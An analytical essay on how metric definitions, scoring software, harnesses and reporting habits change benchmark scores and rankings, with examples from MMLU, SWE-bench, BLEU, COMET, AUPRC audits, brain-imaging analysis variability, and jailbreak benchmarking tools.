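Scoring rules caused a similar dispute in 2023. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, ranked them on its Open LLM Leaderboard partly by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA 65B had a much lower MMLU score on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper, and it ranked below a rival model, Falcon. Analytics India Magazine reported that the researcher Yao Fu had rerun the test and found LLaMA ahead.

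Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to three programs that marked the same questions differently:

- The original program, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as its answer.
- HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, takes the model's most likely next token from its whole vocabulary, which has to be the right letter.
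- The version of EleutherAI's Harness that the leaderboard used compares the probabilities of the four complete answers, each consisting of a letter and its text.

If a model's most likely next word is "Zygote" but it gives the right letter a higher probability than the other three, the original program marks the answer correct, while HELM marks it wrong.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
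| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA 65B lost almost 15 points under the Harness and Falcon 40B lost only 3, so Falcon 40B ranked first there but third under the other two programs. The weakest models scored higher under the Harness. They got about 25%, the same as guessing, when they had to choose a letter, but between 33% and 35% when the Harness compared complete answers. They may have been poor at connecting letters with options while still assigning higher probability to some answer texts than to others.

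The marking rule can't explain every difference in the table. With identical prompts, the original program could never give a lower score than HELM, because a letter that is the most probable token in the entire vocabulary is also more probable than the other three letters. Yet five of the eight models scored higher under HELM. The prompts differed slightly, for example in whether the word "Question:" came before each question, and that may account for these gaps of up to 2.4 points.

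Hugging Face didn't think any rule was clearly best. Comparing only the answer letters gives models a fair chance to show what they know, but it may help weak models too much by ruling out every other response. It also needs probabilities that companies don't always provide for their private models.

EleutherAI's contributors changed the Harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. Even then, the user ykoreeda (2023), in *MMLU reproducibility issue*, couldn't reproduce the leaderboard's overall MMLU score by macro-averaging the subject scores. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

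### Correcting for the length of an answer

Comparing complete answers instead of letters creates a problem because the options can differ in length. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token tends to lower it.

Suppose one option has two tokens, each with a probability of 30%, and another has six tokens, each with a probability of 60%. The short option wins because its total probability is 9%, compared with 4.7% for the long one. Length normalisation removes the penalty for extra tokens by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities and dividing by the number of tokens. Here, that is equivalent to comparing 30% with 60%, so the long option wins instead.

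Omitting this division puts longer answers at a disadvantage, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so adding more of them can only lower the total. Hugging Face gets this backwards when it describes the division as a way to avoid giving longer answers too much advantage.

Averaging an answer's score over its tokens can overcorrect for length. After "the United States of", the word "America" is almost certain, so it raises the answer's average without providing much evidence that the answer is right. The average also depends on the model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Two models could give an answer the same total probability but different averages because one splits it into four tokens and the other into six. Dividing by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, avoids this problem as long as everyone uses the same text.

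### Comparing models across languages

Researchers can't use the same text to compare how well models handle different languages, so they usually take a set of translated sentences and measure how well a model predicts each version. A token to which the model gave a probability of one in eight adds 3 bits to the sentence's total. A lower total is better, but researchers disagree about what to divide it by.

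In this invented example, a model reads one sentence in three languages:

| | English | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 120 | 132 | 180 |
| Bytes | 60 | 48 | 110 |
| Tokens | 12 | 16 | 60 |
| Bits per byte | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Bits per token | 10.0 | 8.3 | 3.0 |

English ranks first by total and last per token. Russian ranks last by total but first per token and per byte. Its total is divided by larger numbers because its letters take two bytes each and a tokeniser trained on little Russian splits it into many small pieces.

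*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested how much this matters with 50 small models, five for each of ten languages. The models were trained on translations of the same text, but the five for each language differed in vocabulary size. Dividing by bytes or characters consistently put Chinese last, because written Chinese is compact. Dividing by tokens mostly ranked the models by vocabulary size, since a smaller vocabulary splits text into more tokens.

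The rankings were almost predictable from text length alone. Bits per byte correlated at −0.94 with the number of bytes, and the per-token score correlated at −0.93 with the number of tokens. The total score, not divided by length, had no statistically significant correlation with the number of bytes, characters or tokens.

The study found the same distortions in BLOOM, a large multilingual model whose training data is well documented. Chinese was the second-largest language in that data but ranked worst per byte, while Russian, which was barely present in it, ranked best per token. Only the total per sentence ranked the four tested languages in order of how much training data they had. That order is a reasonable but imperfect check, since some languages may be easier to learn from the same amount of text.

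Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) argue in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* that sentences with the same meaning needn't be equally predictable. "Can you play chess" and "Do you know how to play chess" could get quite different scores, and a Spanish version might score between them. The choice of English sentence would then determine whether English or Spanish looked better.

*Apples to Apples?* argues that paraphrases vary more freely than translations do. The researchers compared an English text with two independent German translations of it. The total per sentence favoured English whichever translation they used, and also when they picked the better-scoring or the worse-scoring translation of every sentence. The ranking was unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at around 500.

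That is good evidence for using totals on large sets of translations, though this test covered only one pair of languages. Totals aren't useful for comparing texts with different content, and they may partly reflect how much information a language conveys per sentence. Poelman and de Lhoneux also use "negative log-likelihood" inconsistently, for the sum over a sentence in one formula and for the average per token in the next.

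### One right answer or consistently right answers

A model that answers correctly every time may be more valuable to a user than one that does so once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers also repeated the questions.

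The table shows three ways to score the answers. The last column covers 12 of the models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| What counts | Five best models | Twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% | |
| At least one success in the family | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |
| Consistently right across the family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% | 18.6% to 92.4% |

The best and worst of the 12 models are 1.5 points apart when a single success earns credit, but almost 74 points apart when credit requires consistent success. The stricter rule is therefore far more useful for telling models apart on this exam.

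Much of the fall from about 97% to 86% comes from multiplying probabilities, not from a newly discovered weakness. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The same set of answers can produce both scores. The consistency score also helps show whether errors are concentrated in a few families or scattered across many.

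The number of answers behind each score therefore matters, and it is probably more than four per family. If at most 4% of a model's answers are wrong and a family passes only if all four of its answers are right, at most 16% of families can fail. The weakest of the five best models failed 19.5% of families, which is above that limit even after allowing for rounding.

The percentages are also easy to misread. The top model, which Faisal (2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, failed on nearly 8% of families but, like the other leading models, got only 2% to 4% of single answers wrong. Faisal describes the family figure as the model failing nearly 8% of the time.

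Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question chosen for being simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. The exam therefore isn't a random sample of easy questions, and neither figure is a failure rate for easy questions in general. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception.

### Majority votes

Developers can also raise a score with a majority vote, in which the model answers a question several times and submits the most common answer. The table compares this rule with the others for a question with two possible answers, assuming five independent tries.

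| Chance of being right on one try | At least one right | Majority right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 99.1% | 59.0% |
| 60% | 99.0% | 68.3% | 7.8% |
| 40% | 92.2% | 31.7% | 1.0% |

Taking a vote among five answers raises the score on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. A vote doesn't require an answer key to pick out the successful try, as a best-of-five score does, so a user willing to pay for five answers could get the same benefit.

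The trouble starts when a developer compares its own model's vote with a rival's single answer. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported 90.0% on MMLU, ahead of 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4's score came from one direct answer per question, after five examples. For Gemini Ultra, Google sampled 32 answers with written reasoning and took the majority if enough of them agreed, or the model's single most likely answer if they didn't. Google's technical report gave both models' scores under both procedures:

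| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer after five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Up to 32 reasoned answers and a vote | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra scored higher than GPT-4 with reasoning and voting, and lower without them. The procedure added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score and 0.9 to GPT-4's, so Google's choice of procedure decided which company had the better score. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM cited Google's comparison when it complained that developers' non-standard prompting made MMLU scores hard to compare. Google could fairly reply that people use such models with written reasoning for difficult questions. That would justify reporting the 90.0%, but GPT-4 scored 87.3% under the same procedure.

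Parallel computing, where an agent makes several attempts and submits one, can similarly raise coding scores. *Claude Sonnet 5*, a page by the coding-tool vendor Verdent, attributes two SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Anthropic: 77.2% ordinarily and 82.0% with parallel computing. Vals AI measured 70.0% for the same model with its own simple setup, so someone could quote any of the three as the model's score.

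### What side-by-side runs can show

Readers can learn from a footnote that two scores followed different rules, and can sometimes calculate the largest possible effect, as with GPT-5's missing tasks. Measuring the actual effect requires running the same models under the same conditions. Vals AI did this for SWE-bench Verified, using all 500 tasks and mostly one minimal harness (the software that gives a model its tools and passes on its commands).

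| Model | OpenAI's score | Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71.0% (477 tasks) | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 69.8% |

The 10.2-point gap for GPT-5 mini is too large for the task count to explain. Even if GPT-5 mini failed all 23 missing tasks, it would still score 67.7% on the full set. It scores 59.9% on the benchmark's own leaderboard, which also uses the minimal harness, and that is close to Vals AI's figure. So OpenAI's tools, prompt or reasoning settings probably account for most of the difference.

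Vals AI also ran some models in more than one harness. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the minimal harness, 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% in another product, Factory. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in the minimal harness and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was 6.0 points when both used the minimal harness and 9.4 points when each used its own company's product. The 6.0-point lead is the better comparison of the models, but the 9.4-point lead is closer to what a customer choosing between Codex and Claude Code would experience.

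Shared testing conditions also have to stay the same over time for scores to be comparable. SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of its minimal harness aren't necessarily comparable, because the two versions parse a model's commands differently. Epoch's scores rose significantly after it upgraded its harness and limits in February 2026, so it reran the most important models and no longer shows the older results by default.

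Models tested side by side can still run under different settings. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5 by 3.5 points with both at high reasoning effort, whereas Vals AI found a difference of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Vals AI says it runs models with the provider's default settings. By default, GPT-5 reasons at medium effort and GPT-5.1 does not reason. If Vals AI used the defaults for both models, it compared GPT-5 with reasoning to GPT-5.1 without it.

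## Audits of published papers and of metric software

An audit counts how many papers or programs in a defined set have a particular weakness, usually missing information or faulty software. People found most of the discrepancies described so far because someone instead noticed that two numbers disagreed.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They started with 46,114 papers, mostly from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model to 522, and human reviewers to 445. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

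About 78% of the papers defined the ability or behaviour they set out to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, either because many others are possible or because no clear one exists. So about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of the sample, often had contested definitions of terms such as "harmlessness".

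Even this paper is inconsistent about a denominator. In its results, 47.8% is a share of the papers that offered a definition, but in its recommendations the same figure is a share of all benchmarks. The results also show that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get and another 27.0% did so in part, for a total of 39.3%. The recommendations include only the 27.0%.

The most common way to score answers was to check for an exact match:

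| Scoring method | Used at all | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Partial credit for a near match | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Language model as judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Exact matching avoids disagreements between judges but can be very sensitive to format. For example, the cybersecurity model's score rose from 0.3% to 80.0% under a looser matching rule. Only 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

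These percentages are fairly rough. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where random answers would score 0 and perfect agreement would score 1. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and those benchmarks matter a lot in AI safety.

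The figures on definitions concern what a benchmark is meant to measure, not the formula for its score. A paper can define "reasoning" vaguely and still state exactly how it counts a right answer, so the 22% is not the share of papers with an undefined metric.

### What reviews of safety tests count

Two reviews cover safety benchmarks specifically. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 of them and concludes that the field still lacks a shared measurement language. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) records whether each benchmark treats outcomes as simply safe or unsafe, whether it distinguishes degrees of harm, and whether it identifies sources of uncertainty such as disagreement between judges. Its categories don't include the denominator or the number of attempts.

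*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looks at exactly those details in AI developers' own reports. The results it examined use different units:

| Developer | What the result counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Repeated runs of a single task |
| Anthropic | Tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each |
| Google | Challenges with at least one success in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on complexity |

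The range of attempt limits in the last row matters a lot because a model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. An average over challenges with different limits therefore depends partly on how many attempts each challenge received.

According to the audit, a reported 0% doesn't establish that the event never occurred unless the report gives the denominator and the rounding rule. A rate of 0.4% becomes 0% when rounded to a whole number. Even a true count of zero can be weak evidence that the underlying rate is low. After 30 independent attempts without a success, the 95% upper limit on that rate is almost 10%, compared with about 0.1% after 3,000.

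But this audit can't show how common such omissions are, because it covered only one document per developer, the earliest suitable one that had a count and a result at or near zero. A developer that left out a denominator in that document may have given one everywhere else. For attack success rates, Nguyen and colleagues want every report to specify whether its percentage is of answers or of requests.

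### Software that computes the same metric differently

The score a paper reports on a given metric can depend on which program computed it. ROUGE, a standard score for automatic summaries, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores*, a 2023 review of more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE, found that most omitted details needed to reproduce their scores. Many used non-standard packages with defects that made the scores provably wrong. Because papers seldom cited their software, Grusky found it nearly impossible to tell which scores were correct.

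*CiteBench* (2022) reports that two versions of its ROUGE score rose by about 3 points when its developers switched software packages, mainly because the new package reduces words to their stems by default. If the reference is "the dog walked home" and the summary is "the dog walks home", three of the four words match without stemming and all four match with it. Both settings are legitimate, but a new model could score 3 points higher than an old one just because its developers used a different package. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) notes the same problem with BLEU scores.

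The best recomputation of this kind comes from biology. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) compared ten tools that compute the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Researchers often use this score for classifiers that look for something rare. A classifier gives each item a number, and researchers count the items above a cut-off as positive. Lowering the cut-off finds more real positives, which raises recall, but usually also lets in more false ones, which lowers precision. Each cut-off gives one point on a graph of precision against recall, and the score is the area under the curve that joins the points.

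The ten tools join the points in different ways. On one set of predictions about blood cells from COVID-19 patients, they gave six different scores, from 0.416 to 0.684.

That classifier only sorted cells into "yes" and "no", so its curve had very few points. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cells are of the target type, and a classifier picks 50 cells, of which 40 are right. That gives a precision of 80% at a recall of 40%. The only other point comes from picking every cell, which gives a precision of 10% at a recall of 100%. There are at least two ways to calculate the area:

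- With steps, it is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.38.
- With straight lines that start at a precision of 100%, it is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.45, or 0.63.

The straight line between the two points overstates precision. At a recall of 70%, it implies a precision of 45%. But to reach that recall, the classifier would have to accept about 475 of the 950 cells it had rejected, chosen at random. These would contain about 30 more targets, for a total of 70 right out of 525, a precision of only 13%. When items have tied scores, Chen and colleagues therefore treat the straight line as a mistake, not as one option among several. They also found programming bugs.

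Identical predictions could get very different ranks in scientific contests. The cases in the table add up to more than ten because some tools have more than one setting.

| Contest | Entry | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a bowel disease | Submission 26 | First in 8 cases, second or tied for second in 6 |
| Predicting a complication of pregnancy, 13 teams | GZCDC | First in 3 cases, tenth in 4, last in 7 |
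| Predicting which genes a protein controls, 29 classifiers | Other4 | Second with one tool, 25th with another |

The straight-line rule is a differential shift because it helps classifiers more when they give many items the same score. Most of the same tools gave identical values for a related metric, the area under the ROC curve.

Chen and colleagues estimate, from citations and keyword searches, that more than 3,000 published studies have used these tools. The number with wrong results may be lower, because some of the tools had no problems and others are safe with the right settings. The contests were also illustrations, not a random sample of published work.

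### Analysts' freedom in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers have studied the effect of analysts' choices more thoroughly than AI researchers have. Functional MRI records changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Before testing a hypothesis, researchers have to correct the recordings for head movement, smooth them, align the images of different people's brains and decide how strong a signal must be to count as activity.

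*Most brain imaging papers fail to provide enough methodological detail* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an audit by Joshua Carp. Carp found 1,392 brain imaging papers published from 2007 to 2011, took a random sample of 241 from 68 journals, and checked them for 179 methodological decisions. Fewer than half reported how many participants were excluded from the analysis, which is equivalent to a missing denominator. Of the 59% that reported formally correcting for multiple statistical tests, almost a third didn't name the method.

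*On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds* (Carp, 2012) reports 207 different combinations of methods in those 241 papers. Carp thinks the true number was probably higher, because so many papers left out important decisions. Even an audit's count depends on definitions. *Animal Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* puts the number of pipelines at 223. Jarrett mentions 16 software packages and Carp mentions 32, probably because Carp counted different versions as different packages.

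Almost every study has its own pipeline, but the pipelines may differ very little. Ten decisions with two options each allow 1,024 combinations, so two teams can make nearly all the same choices and still have unique pipelines. The differences are a concern only if they affect the results.

Carp ran one dataset, with usable recordings from 13 people, through 6,912 analysis pipelines. He measured brain activity in Z-values, where a single test usually needs about 2 to be statistically significant. At a typical location in the brain, the highest and lowest results were 3.44 apart, so some locations looked strongly active under one pipeline and inactive under another. Two research groups would usually differ by less, because this range covers the extremes of thousands of pipelines. Many pipelines still put the strongest activity in the same few regions.

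In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) had 70 research teams test the same nine hypotheses on the same data. The data came from 108 people making decisions about risky gains and losses. Each team had up to 100 days to analyse the data in its usual way and answer yes or no to each hypothesis, and no two teams used the same workflow.

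| Hypotheses | Teams that answered yes |
|---|---|
| One | 84.3% |
| Five | 21.4% to 37.1% |
| Three | 5.7% |

On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, which is substantial given that the maximum is 50%. The researchers also let other experts bet on the results. Those who weren't on any of the teams expected an average of 69% of teams to answer yes, but only one hypothesis got a yes from more than 37.1% of teams.

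The teams' underlying results were more alike than their answers. Before the teams applied a cut-off for significance, most of their maps of brain activity were positively correlated, and combining the maps showed significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that hiding everything below the cut-off makes studies look more inconsistent than they are, because a tiny difference can determine whether a result is shown at all. The paper cites a later analysis of the 70 teams' maps that found more consistency than people had appreciated.

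I think this is largely right, but the cut-off can't explain all the variation. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same cut-off and the same definition of each brain region to every team's map, the answers still varied about as much. Some of the variation also came from errors. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern from most of the others, and at least four of those teams had set up their statistical model incorrectly.

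Agreement may also depend on the question. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a similar exercise with a technique that uses light to measure blood flow. In 38 analyses of one dataset, at least 80% of the teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group.

Brain imaging is an imperfect guide to AI evaluation. Its raw signals are noisy, and analysts must process them heavily before testing anything. Many AI benchmarks have an answer key and a short scoring program, leaving analysts fewer decisions after the model has answered. The 70 brain-imaging teams also gave yes-or-no answers, which a small change near the cut-off can flip, whereas an AI ranking stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount.

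In other ways AI evaluation may be worse. The 70 teams all analyzed the same recordings, but AI researchers often choose their own prompts, number of attempts and judge, so their data differ before the analysis begins. The seven circuit studies each used a different procedure, which suggests that researchers have many analytic choices, at least in interpretability. AI researchers also compare scores from different papers more directly than brain-imaging researchers compare Z-values.

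### From a missing definition to a wrong conclusion

A paper that doesn't define its metric may still have used the usual definition. Even if it used another one, the score may be almost the same, and a different score may not change the ranking.

Even if most comparisons between papers involve an unreported definition, differences in definition may reverse the order of only a few. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 80% of comparisons involve an unreported definition, that the definitions differ in half of those, and that a tenth of the differences reverse the order. Then 4% of all comparisons are reversed. If half of the differences reverse the order, the figure is 20%. An audit of omissions measures only the first of these three rates.

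*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a study that tried to reproduce results from ten papers with available code or data. Of 120 scores, 60 came out the same, 12 were better, 22 were worse and 26 runs failed. The success rate is therefore 50% of all attempts or 64% of those that finished. In a separate reproduction of six systems, one score was the same and the other five differed by up to 0.036 points, but the contest ranking did not change.

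*mlscorecheck* (2023) presents software that tests whether a paper's scores are possible given the experiment it describes. Its developers had already applied their methods to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. They found that a flaw in how researchers handled the circular field of view had biased the ranking of algorithms in almost all of the papers.

The problem is which pixels the denominator of the accuracy score includes. A retinal photograph is a disc on a dark background, and the background is easy to classify because it contains no vessels. If the disc fills 70% of the image, an algorithm that correctly classifies 95% of the disc and all of the background scores 96.5% on the whole image. It then appears to be better than an algorithm that scored 96% on the disc alone.

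This is much stronger evidence than a count of missing definitions, because the developers checked the published scores against the possible ways of computing them. It also shows that an omission can matter across a whole field when papers keep comparing scores. But retinal imaging has standard public datasets and scores that are easy to check arithmetically, while an attack success rate that depends on a private set of requests and an unpublished judge is much harder to check.

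Khaous and Wisniewski point out that researchers can show that a choice changes a conclusion by varying the choice, but to show that the conclusion is wrong, they need to know the right one. Their vowel study had an independent reference, which safety researchers rarely have. If two reasonable definitions of a successful attack rank two models differently, the reversal doesn't prove that the original ranking was wrong, because both rankings may be right.

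None of these audits estimates what share of AI safety conclusions would change under another reasonable definition. To estimate it, researchers would need to recompute a random sample of published comparisons under the definitions in common use, which requires the recorded outcome of every attempt. Papers that keep such records may be more careful than average, so even that estimate could be too low.

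## What shared code and reporting rules have achieved

The best-documented attempt to standardize how a metric is computed comes from machine translation. Researchers in that field mostly use BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many of a translation's word sequences also appear in a human reference translation. A standard program for computing BLEU came out in 2018, and later surveys show how many papers used it and which problems it did not fix.

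### BLEU before and after a standard program

*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found that papers were reporting incompatible scores as BLEU, mainly because they split text into words differently before counting matches. Suppose the reference is "the rich-text file" and a system writes "a rich-text file". If "rich-text" counts as one word, two of the system's three words match. If it counts as two words, three of four match.

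Post scored the same German-to-English translations in several ways:

| How the text was split | Capitals kept | Everything in lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Common tool, run by the researcher | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| Common tool, with compound words split | 31.7 | 32.9 |
| Official script of WMT, an annual translation contest | 33.0 | 34.2 |

The score varies by three points for the same translations. Across 12 language directions, changing only the splitting method moved it by 0.5 to 1.8 points, often more than the improvement a paper claims.

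Accidents can have a larger effect. Translation systems used to replace rare words with a placeholder, and a researcher who did the same to the reference translation would create false matches between different rare words. In Post's test, this raised an English-to-Finnish BLEU score from 22.2 to 25.4. Readers usually couldn't correct for such differences. Post checked seven influential papers and couldn't tell exactly how four of them had computed BLEU.

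Post's remedy was a program called SacreBLEU. It takes ordinary text, splits the text itself and downloads the reference translations, so researchers have no reason to alter them. It also prints a short string recording the test set, number of references, treatment of capitals, splitting method and software version.

A translation system's score can depend on the number of reference translations and the version of the test. One system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two, because a second reference gives a translation more ways to match. A popular English-to-German test exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

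This approach had a good precedent. Researchers who build parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence, had compared scores across papers for almost thirty years using a shared scoring program. Its settings file specified how to handle awkward cases, such as whether to count punctuation.

### What translation papers did next

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 for *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*. SacreBLEU was gaining users by the end of that period but was still far from standard, even though they counted any paper that used the program for at least one of the systems it compared. Some papers left out the version string, and others compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from different programs.

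Meanwhile, the share of papers that copied scores from earlier papers had grown from very few before 2015 to nearly 40% in 2019 and 2020. Marie and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by taking one system from a Chinese-to-English translation contest and processing its output and references in several common ways. The system's score rose from 36.6 to as much as 39.5, while the top four systems in the contest were only 0.3 points apart.

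Cavalin and colleagues surveyed 345 translation papers from 2020 to 2023, of which 341 used BLEU. Just over half of those (183) referred to SacreBLEU, so uptake was substantial. But 122 papers did not make clear how the researchers had combined the sentences into one score, and only ten stated it explicitly.

Text-generation papers outside translation may be worse. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, examined 110 papers from 2023 and found that 63.6% of those using BLEU gave no details of the implementation. The two surveys measured slightly different things, so the gap between 36% and 63.6% is only suggestive, but we would expect such a gap if a standard program helps most in the field that built it.

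A shared scoring program also can't make the experiments comparable. Marie and colleagues trained English-to-German systems that differed only in the maximum sentence length allowed in the training data. Lowering the limit from 120 word fragments to 60 cut the BLEU score from 30.9 to 26.6, even though SacreBLEU scored both systems. In the survey, 38 of 218 papers from 2019 and 2020 had all five bad habits: they relied only on BLEU, copied scores, didn't use SacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems built on different data.

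All these surveys measure habits. None of them recomputed the published comparisons, so they can't show how many wrong conclusions SacreBLEU has prevented.

### The same problem in a newer metric

Many translation researchers have since moved to COMET, a family of neural networks trained to predict human ratings. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that this move had brought back the problem SacreBLEU was meant to solve. Different COMET models give different scores, and 50 of the 417 papers they checked (12%) didn't name the model used.

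Naming the scoring model isn't always enough to make scores comparable. Anyone who installed COMET under an old version of Python got an old version of the scoring software without warning. The same model then gave the same English-to-German translations 0.796 instead of 0.837, and the same English-to-Chinese translations 0.911 instead of 0.862. Because the error lowered some scores and raised others, it was harder to notice than one that shifted them all in the same direction.

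Very low-precision arithmetic, which some users might choose to save time, can also distort the scores. Halving the usual precision made no meaningful difference. But at the lowest precision setting, the average English-to-Chinese score rose from 0.842 to 0.881, while the share of system pairs that COMET ranked in the same order as human judges fell from 93% to 61%.

Zouhar and colleagues responded with sacreCOMET, which prints a string listing the Python version, the COMET version, the arithmetic precision and the model. The tool is sensible, but translation researchers had known about the problem for six years and had to solve it again for their next metric.

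### Evaluation code for language models

Language-model researchers have tried to standardise whole test procedures, which involve many more decisions than a single formula. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and found that the choice of source could decide whether two models looked equal:

| Source | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Gap |
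|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 59.4 | 60.2 | 0.8 |
| Meta's description of Llama 3 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 11.0 |
| OLMES | 67.3 | 79.3 | 12.0 |

The leaderboard and Meta both showed the models 25 worked examples. The main documented difference is that the leaderboard compared the probabilities of complete answers, while Meta had the models choose a letter, the same difference that led to the MMLU dispute.

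OLMES (Open Language Model Evaluation Standard) covers ten multiple-choice tests. It specifies the wording of each prompt, five worked examples per test, the questions to sample from large tests and the correction for answer length. On some tests, it divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone, so that a phrase that is likely in any context gets no advantage.

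A fixed rule could be unfair to models that would do better under another one. Gu and colleagues checked this for answer-length corrections on 15 models. Depending on the test, the fixed choices gave scores 0 to 1.1 points lower than choosing the best correction for each model. These differences are small compared with the gaps in the table.

The table also contains rare evidence that different groups can get nearly the same result. The OLMES and Meta scores differ by 0.3 points on one model and 0.7 on the other, even though OLMES used five examples and Meta used 25. Two models on one test are a small sample, but this suggests that scores can agree well once the most important choices match.

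Identical published numbers are weaker evidence. The papers introducing Llama 2 and Falcon give the same scores for both Llama 2 models, 45.9 and 49.4, but the Falcon team may have copied them from the Llama 2 paper.

EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness takes a looser approach. Its developers supply a default procedure for each test but let users change any part of it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, explain how they choose the defaults:

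1. If the people who train models agree on a procedure, the harness uses it.
2. Otherwise, it uses the test's official code, if that is clear.
3. Failing that, it uses whatever most evaluators have agreed on.
4. If practice is divided, the developers choose among the common versions.

Biderman and colleagues argue that the companies that train models should come first because they are hard to influence and often don't let outsiders test their models, so anyone who wants comparable numbers has to copy their methods. That is realistic, but it gives these companies a large say in how everyone else tests models, and they have the most to gain from a flattering procedure.

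The harness also fixes how scores are averaged, a detail that papers often leave out. It computes MMLU as a micro average over all questions, as the official script does. A macro average over the 57 subjects can differ by several percentage points.

Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, say that naming its version and the test has become a de facto reporting standard, but they don't give a count of papers to support this. They have stronger evidence that the harness's details matter, because people have tuned models to the exact separator characters in particular versions to score better on a leaderboard. A fixed procedure makes scores comparable, but it also lets developers tune their models to that procedure.

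### Shared pipelines for safety and interpretability

The tools for testing jailbreaks and sparse autoencoders are younger, and each fixes a different part of the measurement.

| Tool | Choices it fixes | Choices it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, response length, judge | How much effort each attack may use |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful goals, model settings, judge | How researchers implement each attack |
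| AdversariaLLM | Text formatting, records of effort | Which of 13 judges to use |
| SAEBench | A common set of evaluations | Which evaluation matters most |

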